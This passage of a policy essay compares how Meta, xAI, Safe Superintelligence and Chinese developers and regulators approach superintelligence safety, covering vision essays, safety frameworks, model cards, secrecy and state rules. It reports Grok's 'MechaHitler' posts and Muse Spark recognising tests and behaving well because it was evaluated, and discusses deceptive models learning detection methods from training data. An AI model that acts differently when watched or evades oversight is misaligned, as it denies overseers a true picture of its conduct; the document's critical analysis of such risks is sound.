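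Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg mostly responds to such fears by comparing AI to earlier disruptive inventions, though none of those could improve itself. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he believes each one frightened people and left more of them prosperous.

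### Musk's truth-seeking AI

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said the safest way to build an AI was to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (CMSWire). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a critical essay on Astral Codex Ten, quotes him adding that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He also said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

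The argument is that an AI that wants above all to understand the universe will prefer an interesting world to a dull one, and will want people to survive because they make the world more interesting. Part of the appeal is that nobody would have to write down a complete list of human values first. An AI committed to truth might also be easier to oversee, because it could report its own faults honestly. But an AI could seek the truth without always telling it, just as a detective may lie to a suspect to find out what happened.

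The standard objection is that being interesting doesn't protect anyone. Biologists find mice interesting and experiment on them. A curious superintelligence might want to see how people behave in a famine, or might keep a small group of them and use the rest of the planet for something else. Musk's comparison with the empty surface of Mars is also too easy, because people would have to be more interesting than whatever else a superintelligence could make with the same land and energy, including new kinds of minds.

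*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post that treats Musk's idea as actively harmful, challenges the notion of curiosity itself. It argues that people mostly want the truth because accurate predictions help them achieve other goals. If an AI values truth in that way, its other goals will decide how it treats people, and Musk hasn't said what those goals should be. The post grants that some truth-seeking has other motives, as with a child who loves dinosaurs. But that child is curious about dinosaurs in particular, and xAI would need a way to ensure that its AI was as fond of people.

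Musk has proposed a goal for the AI but no way of getting an AI to adopt it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", and staff had to delete most of the more offensive posts, as Fortune (2025) reported. The episode suggests that xAI couldn't reliably produce the character it wanted in a system far weaker than a superintelligence, though one bad episode with a chatbot can't refute a theory about superintelligence.

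### What the visions leave out

The table below shows how well these visions meet the three parts of the Index's strategy indicator. For comparison, it also includes a public essay on superintelligence by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI.

| What the Index asks for | Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Musk, July 2023 | Suleyman, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda for alignment and control | No | Redefines alignment as serving each user; no method | Names a goal; no method | No; says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer |
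| Way to detect a misaligned system and stop it escaping | No | Labs should watch its objectives; no method | No | No |
| Protocol for warning signs | No | Labs should "coordinate and adjust" | No | No |
| Conditions for halting | No | No; board approves criteria for release | No; would pause if he could | No |
| Cyber-defences that could resist a hostile state | No | Help for government systems; nothing on Meta's own | No | No |
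| Who controls the system afterwards | Each user | Each user, within a balance of power | No | People, through limits on scope and autonomy |
| Guard against insiders seizing power | No | Partly, through the board | No | No |
| Sharing the benefits | Broad access | Free versions, with an auction for extra computing power | No | Wants wide benefits; no mechanism |

The August 2026 essay answers the governance questions best. Zuckerberg says who should direct superintelligence, how Meta would price it, and how the company would limit his own authority. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who refuse him, so the safeguard is weaker than it sounds, though still more than Musk offered in 2023. On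 the technical questions, Zuckerberg offers little beyond his expectation that users will reject agents they can't trust.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) gives no technical plan either, but he admits it. He asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter, and writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has encountered has a reassuring answer. He adds that every lab would have to keep such systems contained forever.

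Suleyman's way around the problem is to build specialized systems with limits on their autonomy. He thinks these pose less severe alignment problems, which is plausible. His example is a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult case challenges, while doctors solved about 20% at best. But one of his three planned applications, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act and feel supported, isn't a narrow system. Outsiders could at least check Microsoft's later products against his limits, whereas they would struggle to name a product that Musk's principle rules out.

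### Meta's framework and model reports

The argument for a public vision also depends on the claim that companies can handle technical risks model by model, and Meta has done a fair amount to support that claim. Its first framework covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular attack scenario. In the 2025 version, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

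Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, adds loss of control, the danger most relevant to superintelligence, as a third domain. It also softens Meta's strongest promise by replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level. The earlier rule already let work continue if mitigation succeeded, so the change matters most when mitigation fails, which is when a stopping rule is needed. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

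Meta has used the new framework for its Muse models. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests Meta ran in all three domains before launch, how it decided to release the model, and how it protects the model's trained parameters from theft. Zuckerberg's essays don't discuss protection against theft. A report on Muse Spark Contemplating covers a "targeted subset" of the tests, those most relevant to that version. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta again assessed all three domains in full.

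The reports are useful, but they depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The model often identified a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta deserves credit for letting an outside firm test the model. But if a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, its developer learns little about how it would behave otherwise, and this problem is likely to get worse as models become more capable.

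In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His statement is the best evidence so far that the company's process can hold back a product. A delay costs money, and Zuckerberg had written a month earlier that delaying releases by even a month could cede America's lead. A published account of which threshold the model had reached and who ordered the delay would be stronger evidence.

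### xAI's framework and release record

xAI has published at least four versions of its safety framework. The draft that xAI (2025) issued in February 2025 applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing that the company was selling or training. Most of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%", with a suggested figure in brackets. xAI promised an updated version within three months, which would have been by 20 May. The version that replaced the draft is dated 20 August.

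| Version | Tests for loss of control | Numerical limits for release | If a system threatens catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Honesty, power-seeking, resistance to correction | Placeholders with examples | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily |
| August 2025 | Honesty, flattery | Two | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |
| December 2025 | Honesty, flattery | The same two | "may" |
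| June 2026 | Unnamed benchmarks, simulated deployments | None | "may" |

In the August version, xAI (2025) committed to two limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. The MASK limit is very lax for a company whose safety theory rests on truth-seeking, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. The company had also dropped the draft's proposed tests for whether a model seeks power or resists having its values changed, which were the tests most relevant to whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

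The language also loosened. In the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" results fell within the stated thresholds, while in the August version the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. xAI replaced placeholders with real figures, which made parts of the framework easier to check, but it committed to less if a check failed.

The December version from xAI (2025) kept both numbers and adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's new transparency law. It also mentions reviewing risks such as "oversight evasion" before a model goes into wide internal use, since a dangerous system could do harm before release. In June 2026, xAI (2026) rewrote the document around the terminology of the European Union's code of practice and dropped both numbers. The company now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will continue developing or releasing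 a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". The framework still describes scenarios in which AI escapes its developers' control as "speculative".

Based on evidence collected before the June version, the Future of Life Institute complained that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision. The June version requires evaluations before public release, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a model has breached one.

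Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI* dates the renamed SpaceX division to 6 May 2026, though the June framework still calls the company xAI LLC.

xAI's record on system cards is mixed. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company says that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July, both launched without one, and a card for Grok 4 followed in August. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 came with cards later that year. Publishing a card doesn't guarantee that its tests are adequate. The Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The Information has also reported that xAI broke its safety policy with a coding model.

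Devin Kim, one of xAI's early engineers, makes a more serious accusation. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, claiming that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes his account. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his efforts to introduce it. He also alleges that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk.

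Ba led research and safety at xAI until he left in February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). When Kim lost his job, xAI's framework promised that employees could report breaches of it anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". That promise is missing from the version xAI published three weeks after he sued. xAI may have dropped it while rewriting the framework for European rules, and the new version still lists employees among the people who can raise an alarm.

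### What a vision can commit a leader to

A vision essay can publicly commit a leader to a purpose in front of employees, customers and investors. Some of the promises in Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay are specific enough to check. He says Meta will offer free versions of its AI, release some open models again, build a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's data, and let the board approve release criteria. If Meta abandons any of these promises, people can cite the essay to hold him to account.

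The broader purpose is much harder to break. Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that Meta was the company "primarily focused" on superintelligence for individuals. Two months later, Meta decided to keep Muse Wonder closed and sell to businesses. That seems at odds with the essay but doesn't contradict it, because he had promised only "some" open models and never ruled out business customers. By contrast, the commitment "we will stop development" was specific enough for outsiders to notice when it was dropped.

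Kim's lawsuit claims that Musk wanted safety but that the manager one level down ignored him. If that is true, it shows another limit of a public vision. A leader's stated purpose can't prevent this unless someone has the authority to stop a project and the job security to use it.

A public vision combined with careful testing may be reasonable for today's models, and Meta's delayed launch suggests that it can work. It is much less suited to superintelligence. The danger Zuckerberg describes begins with a system that improves itself inside a lab, before anyone decides whether to release it. He has given Meta's board authority over releases, so by his own reasoning the directors could act too late.

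## The argument for keeping safety work private: Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has published less than Meta or xAI. Its defenders can say this is deliberate, since even a company that takes alignment seriously can do harm by describing work that rivals or attackers could use. SSI has never set out this argument in full. It says it does safety research but keeps the content secret, and it has not said whether it has a plan for when to stop and who would decide.

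### SSI's first two years

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024 with a one-page website. The company promised "one goal and one product" and said it would work on safety and capabilities in tandem, as technical problems. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead", which would let it "scale in peace". It also said its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

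Sutskever told reporters at the time that SSI would sell nothing before superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him explaining that he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", internet companies' term for content moderation.

SSI had no product when it raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in early 2025 at about $32 billion. Meta tried to buy the company that year, but Sutskever refused. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's superintelligence lab, and Sutskever replaced him.

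The fullest account of SSI's thinking is *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025), Sutskever's November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever argued that AI had advanced since 2020 mainly through larger models and more data, and that further progress would need new ideas. Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever saw merit in the plan because it spares a company the daily pressure of the market, but gave two reasons SSI might abandon it. Superintelligence could take longer than he hoped, and it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work in the world. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do affects people far less than watching an AI do it. He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

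Sutskever also thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that AIs might one day vastly outnumber people, who would then get a small share of such a system's concern. Sutskever granted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but said companies would benefit from a short list of such ideas. He would also like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, but did not know how to impose one.

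### The model that investors announced

In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) and SSI announced a partnership that would give SSI about ten times its previous computing power. NVIDIA also bought a stake in SSI, reportedly for $5 billion. The companies wrote that SSI had spent two years on a new research direction toward "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", and that NVIDIA had invested after "rare access" to closely guarded research. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up.

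Rumors of a first model followed within weeks. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how they arose. Gavin Baker, whose fund has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company would release a model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had access to a new model, which he didn't name the developer of, and that it would be the year's most important release. Another commentator passed on an unverified rumor that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A day later Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the launch was due by early the following week. Sutskever stayed silent.

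As of 14 November, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The firm's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gave SSI an 8% chance of showing anything before the end of the year. SSI has no released model to write a system card for, and it hasn't published a safety framework either.

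If the rumors about continual learning are right, an ordinary system card would not be enough, because the model would keep changing after the card was written. Outsiders would also need to know how SSI retests the model after it learns something new. The Israeli AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told Globes that constant learning could change such a model in unexpected ways, and that nobody has shown SSI's model to be safer than others.

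### When a safety method also improves capabilities

A method for making an AI reliably do what people intend might well make it more useful too. Publishing that method would then speed up every developer, including careless ones.

Sutskever's view of alignment fits this premise well. He suggested to Patel that many alignment failures may be cases of unreliable generalization, in which a model learns human values and then misapplies them in a new situation. He also thinks poor generalization is what holds current models back compared with people. If he is right about both, one discovery could improve both alignment and capability. When Patel asked what the missing idea might be, Sutskever said he had opinions but that companies no longer discuss every machine-learning idea freely.

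Some of his earlier work shows how the two can overlap. In December 2023, the OpenAI team that he co-led published an experiment on whether people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor, training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an extra training technique, GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above its supervisor. Researchers learned something about oversight from the experiment, and also how to get good performance from poor training data.

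Safety and capability work overlap only partly, though. Much of what belongs in a safety strategy, such as tests for deception or the name of the person who can stop a training run, won't make anyone's model more capable. When a discovery improves both safety and capability, keeping it secret also denies rivals the safety benefit.

Some made-up numbers show what that costs. Suppose a method halves the chance of catastrophe, from 20% to 10%, for whoever builds superintelligence with it, and suppose SSI has a 10% chance of getting there first. If SSI keeps the method private, the overall risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 19%. If it publishes and half of its rivals adopt the method, the risk falls to 14.5%. Publishing is therefore the safer choice unless its side effects, such as a faster race, add more than 4.5 percentage points of risk. More generally, the benefit of publishing is

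(1 − *w*) × *a* × (*r* − *r′*),

where *w* is the company's chance of being first, *a* is the share of rivals who would adopt the method, and *r* and *r′* are the risks without it and with it. If SSI had a 90% chance of being first, the benefit would shrink to half a point, and quite small side effects would justify secrecy. The argument for withholding a safety method thus works best for a company that is almost sure to win. SSI has about 50 employees and no released model, so it would need a good reason to think that of itself.

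The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried secrecy for much the same reason. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who ran it, announced that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. He worried that the insights MIRI was looking for could also advance capabilities, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later he wrote that the research had largely failed, and MIRI moved its main efforts elsewhere. Outsiders can't judge whether it withheld anything dangerous, or whether critics would have found the flaws sooner. Unlike SSI, MIRI published its policy and the reasons for it, so people could argue with them.

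### Helping attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "Information Hazards" (2011) introduced the usual term for this worry. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The danger can come from sharing detailed data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, from sharing an idea without details, or from drawing attention to something already public. An AI company that describes how its safeguards failed may help attackers in any of these ways.

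SSI has less to fear from publishing its safety work than most developers. It has no public product, so nobody can use a description of its safeguards to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. But a rival or a hostile state would like to steal its research and trained models, so SSI would be foolish to publish the details of how it guards them.

A future AI is a less familiar kind of attacker. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a deceptive model's training data could include the published method meant to catch it. Meta's Muse Spark already recognized many of Apollo Research's tests. SSI could filter its own documents out of its training data, but it couldn't make rivals do the same. Filtering would also be harder for a model that keeps learning from what it reads after release.

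Security engineers usually answer arguments for secrecy with a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish after about 90 days, when users have had time to install a fix. This practice suits AI safeguards less well because a developer may not be able to repair a weakness that a model has learned. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to most of a safety strategy, because a plan for controlling superintelligence is inadequate if it fails once the superintelligence has read it.

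Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. SSI and NVIDIA have given intelligence services a reason to look at SSI by advertising its "closely guarded research" and a $5 billion investor who liked what it saw.

### Feeding a race

Publishing may also push rivals to hurry. Bostrom's reasoning in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017) supports secrecy for some kinds of information and publication for others. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, for people alive now and for later generations. Openness about source code, science, and possibly capabilities could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrives, making a developer that took extra time over safety more likely to lose.

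SSI's record in the summer of 2026 was nearly the opposite of what Bostrom recommends. The public learned that SSI had research worth scaling up, that its computing power would grow tenfold, and that an investor expected the release of the year, but nothing about its safety methods beyond the words "robustly aligned". SSI didn't control what its investors posted, and the August posts named no company. But SSI did put its name to the July announcement, from which rivals could learn that a lab led by one of the field's best-known scientists believed it had found something worth scaling up.

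*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes much further than Bostrom. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group prefers companies "scaling slowly and safely together" to companies racing in secret. Its proposal depends on the international deal, which would slow everyone down while the research spreads. Without a deal, publishing everything would help the laggards catch up and leave nobody with a reason to wait, which is Bostrom's worry. *AI 2040* is therefore a good argument for ending secrecy by agreement, but a weaker one for SSI publishing its methods alone.

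### Plans written too early

A plan for a system that nobody has built will probably be wrong. If a company publishes one, governments may relax, and employees may defend the plan even after evidence contradicts it. Sutskever made a related point to Patel, that AI is difficult to discuss because people are talking about systems that don't yet exist. Z.ai gave a similar reason for keeping its strategy private.

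Sutskever has seen a published safety plan fail. In July 2023, he and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to solve the central technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Anyone reassured by the announcement had been misled. But because OpenAI had published its promise, Fortune could report that the team never received its fifth, which outsiders would not have noticed if the promise had been private.

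Saying little also hasn't kept SSI from misleading people about its strategy. Sutskever told Patel on his podcast in November 2025 that the company might not go straight to superintelligence. Eight months later, in the announcement with NVIDIA, SSI still described itself as "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab".

Companies can handle the problem of early plans by dating them, listing what they are unsure of and revising them in public. Meta and xAI have both revised their safety frameworks, and because the old versions were available, critics could see what got weaker.

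### What secrecy costs everyone else

If SSI succeeds, what it builds will affect everybody, including people who have never heard of the company. They have a claim to some account of the danger and of what SSI is doing about it, though not to the technical details. Sutskever himself chose the comparison with nuclear safety. People who live near a nuclear reactor can't demand its blueprints, but in the United States its operator must submit a safety analysis to a regulator, which publishes much of it and withholds trade secrets and security details. SSI has so far offered the public much less than a reactor operator has to.

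Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes. SSI's roughly 50 staff were selected partly because they believe in the project, so they are poorly placed to notice an assumption they all share. NVIDIA did look at the research, but according to Globes, SSI would probably repay the investment by buying NVIDIA's processors. Such an investor mainly wants to know whether the research will scale.

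Nobody can check SSI's founding promise that safety will "always remain ahead" of capabilities, because the company hasn't explained what it would measure on either side. Perhaps even its own staff couldn't tell if safety had fallen behind. Sutskever may be sincere. He voted in 2023 to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, partly out of concern about how the company was being run, and lost his position there as a result. That record is a reason to trust his motives, but it doesn't show whether his method works. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, Zvi wrote under the heading "There Is No Plan" and invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it.

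### What SSI could disclose without its methods

SSI has at least four options between telling the public everything and telling it nothing, and they differ in who sees what.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | Who sees the methods | Remaining reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish goals and stopping rules | What the AI is for, what would halt work, who decides | Nobody outside SSI | Very little |
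| Confidential government review | Whether a plan exists and whether officials find it serious | A few officials | Leaks; officials may want the capabilities |
| Outside evaluators inside the lab | Test results, and whether staff follow the rules | Evaluators bound by confidentiality | Leaks to rivals |
| Delayed publication | Nearly everything, but late | Everyone, after the delay | Security details; methods still in use |

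Publishing its **goals and stopping rules** would reveal the least about SSI's work. Sutskever has already discussed care for sentient life on a podcast, so an official page would reveal little more. People would have strong opinions about that goal, since an AI that weighs the interests of AIs against theirs differs from one that serves them. A stopping rule could be just as short. For example, SSI might commit not to train a model beyond a stated amount of computing power until it passes certain tests for deception, and name a person outside the management who could enforce the limit. Rivals would learn how cautious SSI is but nothing about how its models work. If SSI later announced that it had stopped, they would learn that it had reached something worrying, which could spur them on, but the announcement would also give everyone else a warning they need.

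The moment for such a rule is now, because a tenfold increase in computing power is the sort of step it ought to govern.

**Government review** has recent precedents. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. But that review came just before a public release. SSI may not release anything until it has a superintelligence, so its reviewers would have to come in earlier, for example before each large training run. They would also have to judge a research program, which is harder than testing a finished model.

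Governments can be unreliable partners too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities. Zvi's *AI #188* reported that the White House was cutting off the institute's access, and *AI #190* reported that the institute had it back. A company that relied on a single institute could lose its only outside check for reasons unrelated to safety. Officials might also care more about what the system can do for their country than whether it is safe.

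Outside evaluators would work in the lab for months, with access to models and staff. The White House accord, which SSI didn't sign, calls for them, and OpenAI has begun to admit some, though Zvi calls them only "somewhat embedded". Their findings can be useful to the public without exposing methods. For example, Apollo publicly reported that Muse Spark recognized its tests, which didn't show rivals how to train the model. Leaks are a more serious risk at SSI than at a large company, because one evaluator in a lab of 50 could come to understand most of the research, but for the same reason that evaluator could learn a good deal about whether the research is safe.

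SSI would find it hard to refuse a confidential safety review on principle, since it has already given NVIDIA confidential access to its research. It evidently trusts a confidentiality agreement enough to do this with a company that supplies and invests in its competitors, and it could ask a safety reviewer to sign the same agreement.

Delaying publication addresses most of the worry about rivals, because methods lose their commercial value as others catch up. If SSI had adopted a two-year delay when it was founded, its work from the summer of 2024 would already be public. SSI could publish failed approaches sooner so that other researchers don't repeat them. But delayed publication doesn't help if superintelligence arrives before the delay ends. SSI would also need different delays for different kinds of work, since two years could easily be too long for a safety method and too short for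 a capability method that still gives the company an advantage.

Given these options, some arguments for secrecy are stronger than others. The strongest is the worry that safety methods reveal capability methods. It can justify keeping a method private for a time, if SSI lets a reviewer examine it, but not keeping a goal or a stopping rule private. The worry about attackers justifies permanent secrecy about the details of how SSI guards its models, and perhaps about some of its tests for deception. The worry about a race applies to capability results, the one subject on which SSI has given hints. The worry that early plans mislead is very weak, since a company can date a plan and change it. None of the four arguments justifies withholding a page that names SSI's goal, the conditions under which it would stop, and the person who could make it stop.

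## The argument that safety is the government's job: Chinese developers

Chinese developers have a defense that SSI doesn't. Their government registers AI services, sets tests for them and can take them off the market, so a company could say it answers to officials for safety and doesn't owe the public a plan of its own. Officials have made parts of this argument, though no major Chinese developer appears to have made it in full.

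### What the companies want to build

Alibaba has the most explicit ambitions. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective" (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, in a speech in Hangzhou, he said that AGI now appeared inevitable and that AI would then go on to become artificial superintelligence.

Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has an English transcript of the speech, in which Wu described three stages. AI has already learned from what people have written, and it is now learning to act for them by using software tools and writing code. In the last stage it surpasses them. Wu thinks that to do this, AI needs raw data from the physical world, instead of people's summaries, and the ability to teach itself. Models would build their own training infrastructure, upgrade their own architecture, and adjust their parameters with every interaction. Alibaba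 planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years.

Wu was describing recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Meta's Alexandr Wang, and he treated it as good news. He asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. His answer began "We are optimistic about the future", and he then described AI writing software overnight and a world where everyone might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them. He didn't say how Alibaba would check what a self-modifying system had become, or what would make the company stop.

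*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a commentary by someone who watched the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelized for superintelligence. Wu made a similar forecast at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, according to Zhang (2025).

The other leading developers talk about AGI, and none of their statements goes as far as Wu's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in his July 2024 interview that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive within our lifetimes. Z.ai presents itself as a lab working toward AGI that benefits humanity. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, has also named AGI as his goal. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, set up Seed Edge, a research program for long-term work on AGI, in early 2025.

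### The case for leaving safety to the state

A company that publishes its own doctrine on how humanity should survive superintelligence claims an authority that nobody gave it. This can look odd, as in Zuckerberg's essays, where one founder proposes how to balance power across the whole world. In China, a chief executive who did the same would seem presumptuous, because the Communist Party expects to decide such questions.

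State rules could also fix a weakness of voluntary company policies, which bind only the companies that wrote them. The leading American developers have weakened their promises to pause, in some cases because a rival might not pause too. A regulator can impose the same limit on every developer in the country and punish those that ignore it.

Chinese officials talk in similar terms. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 (quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful but governable technology, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Standard. They rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security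 assessments and outside testing. Unlike Anthropic, they haven't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

State media also distrust companies that offer to govern themselves. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development that month, a China Daily editorial called their appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. According to CNA, it compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China Daily is partisan, but leading companies that write the safety rules could write them to favor themselves.

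Many Western critics of AI companies would accept much of this argument, because they also want governments to set the limits. But the argument holds only as far as a government has set those limits, and China's binding rules mostly deal with other issues.

### What the binding rules cover

China's main rules for chatbots are interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Under these measures, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

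TC260, a standards committee under the regulator, spelled out the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard has since replaced that document. Under the 2024 version, a developer samples its training data and discards any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The developer also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining the socialist system to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

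These tests may work well enough for offensive or politically unwelcome answers, where the authorities can tolerate 100 failures in 1,000. They provide almost no information about a system that needs to escape only once. The February 2024 document asked developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself. But the first draft of the national standard, from that May, didn't specify any long-term risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

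The measures also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. This exemption is sensible for ordinary research, but it leaves the same gap as Zuckerberg's safeguard, since a superintelligence could become dangerous before its developer has a service to register.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in a file's hidden data. A newer regulation on companion chatbots bans AI partners for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The pattern fits an earlier conclusion by two China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy,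 discrimination and jobs in a supporting role.

### Loss of control in government guidance

Chinese authorities address loss of control mainly in the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 and the national computer emergency team released version 2.0 in September 2025, with help from universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. One of its principles is to prevent a loss of control that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity". The framework calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025).

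Guidance of this kind can turn into rules quickly. TC260 mapped out the standards it needed for the first framework within four months, and some of those standards, covering labelling, were in force nine months later. Version 2.0 proposed grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organizations to help turn that scheme into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

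Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. State research institutes and companies again took part in the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. A year earlier, Wu had presented recursive self-improvement as the road to superintelligence. Version 3.0 keeps the principle on loss of control and adds a long appendix on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority.

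### Whether any binding rule applies to superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese regulation listed no binding rule on existential safety, not even a draft. The only guidance it listed was Framework 2.0 and remarks by two leaders. Premier Li Qiang said AI must remain a tool that people control. Xi Jinping's quoted remark is about building an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software, which has more to do with foreign suppliers than with runaway AI.

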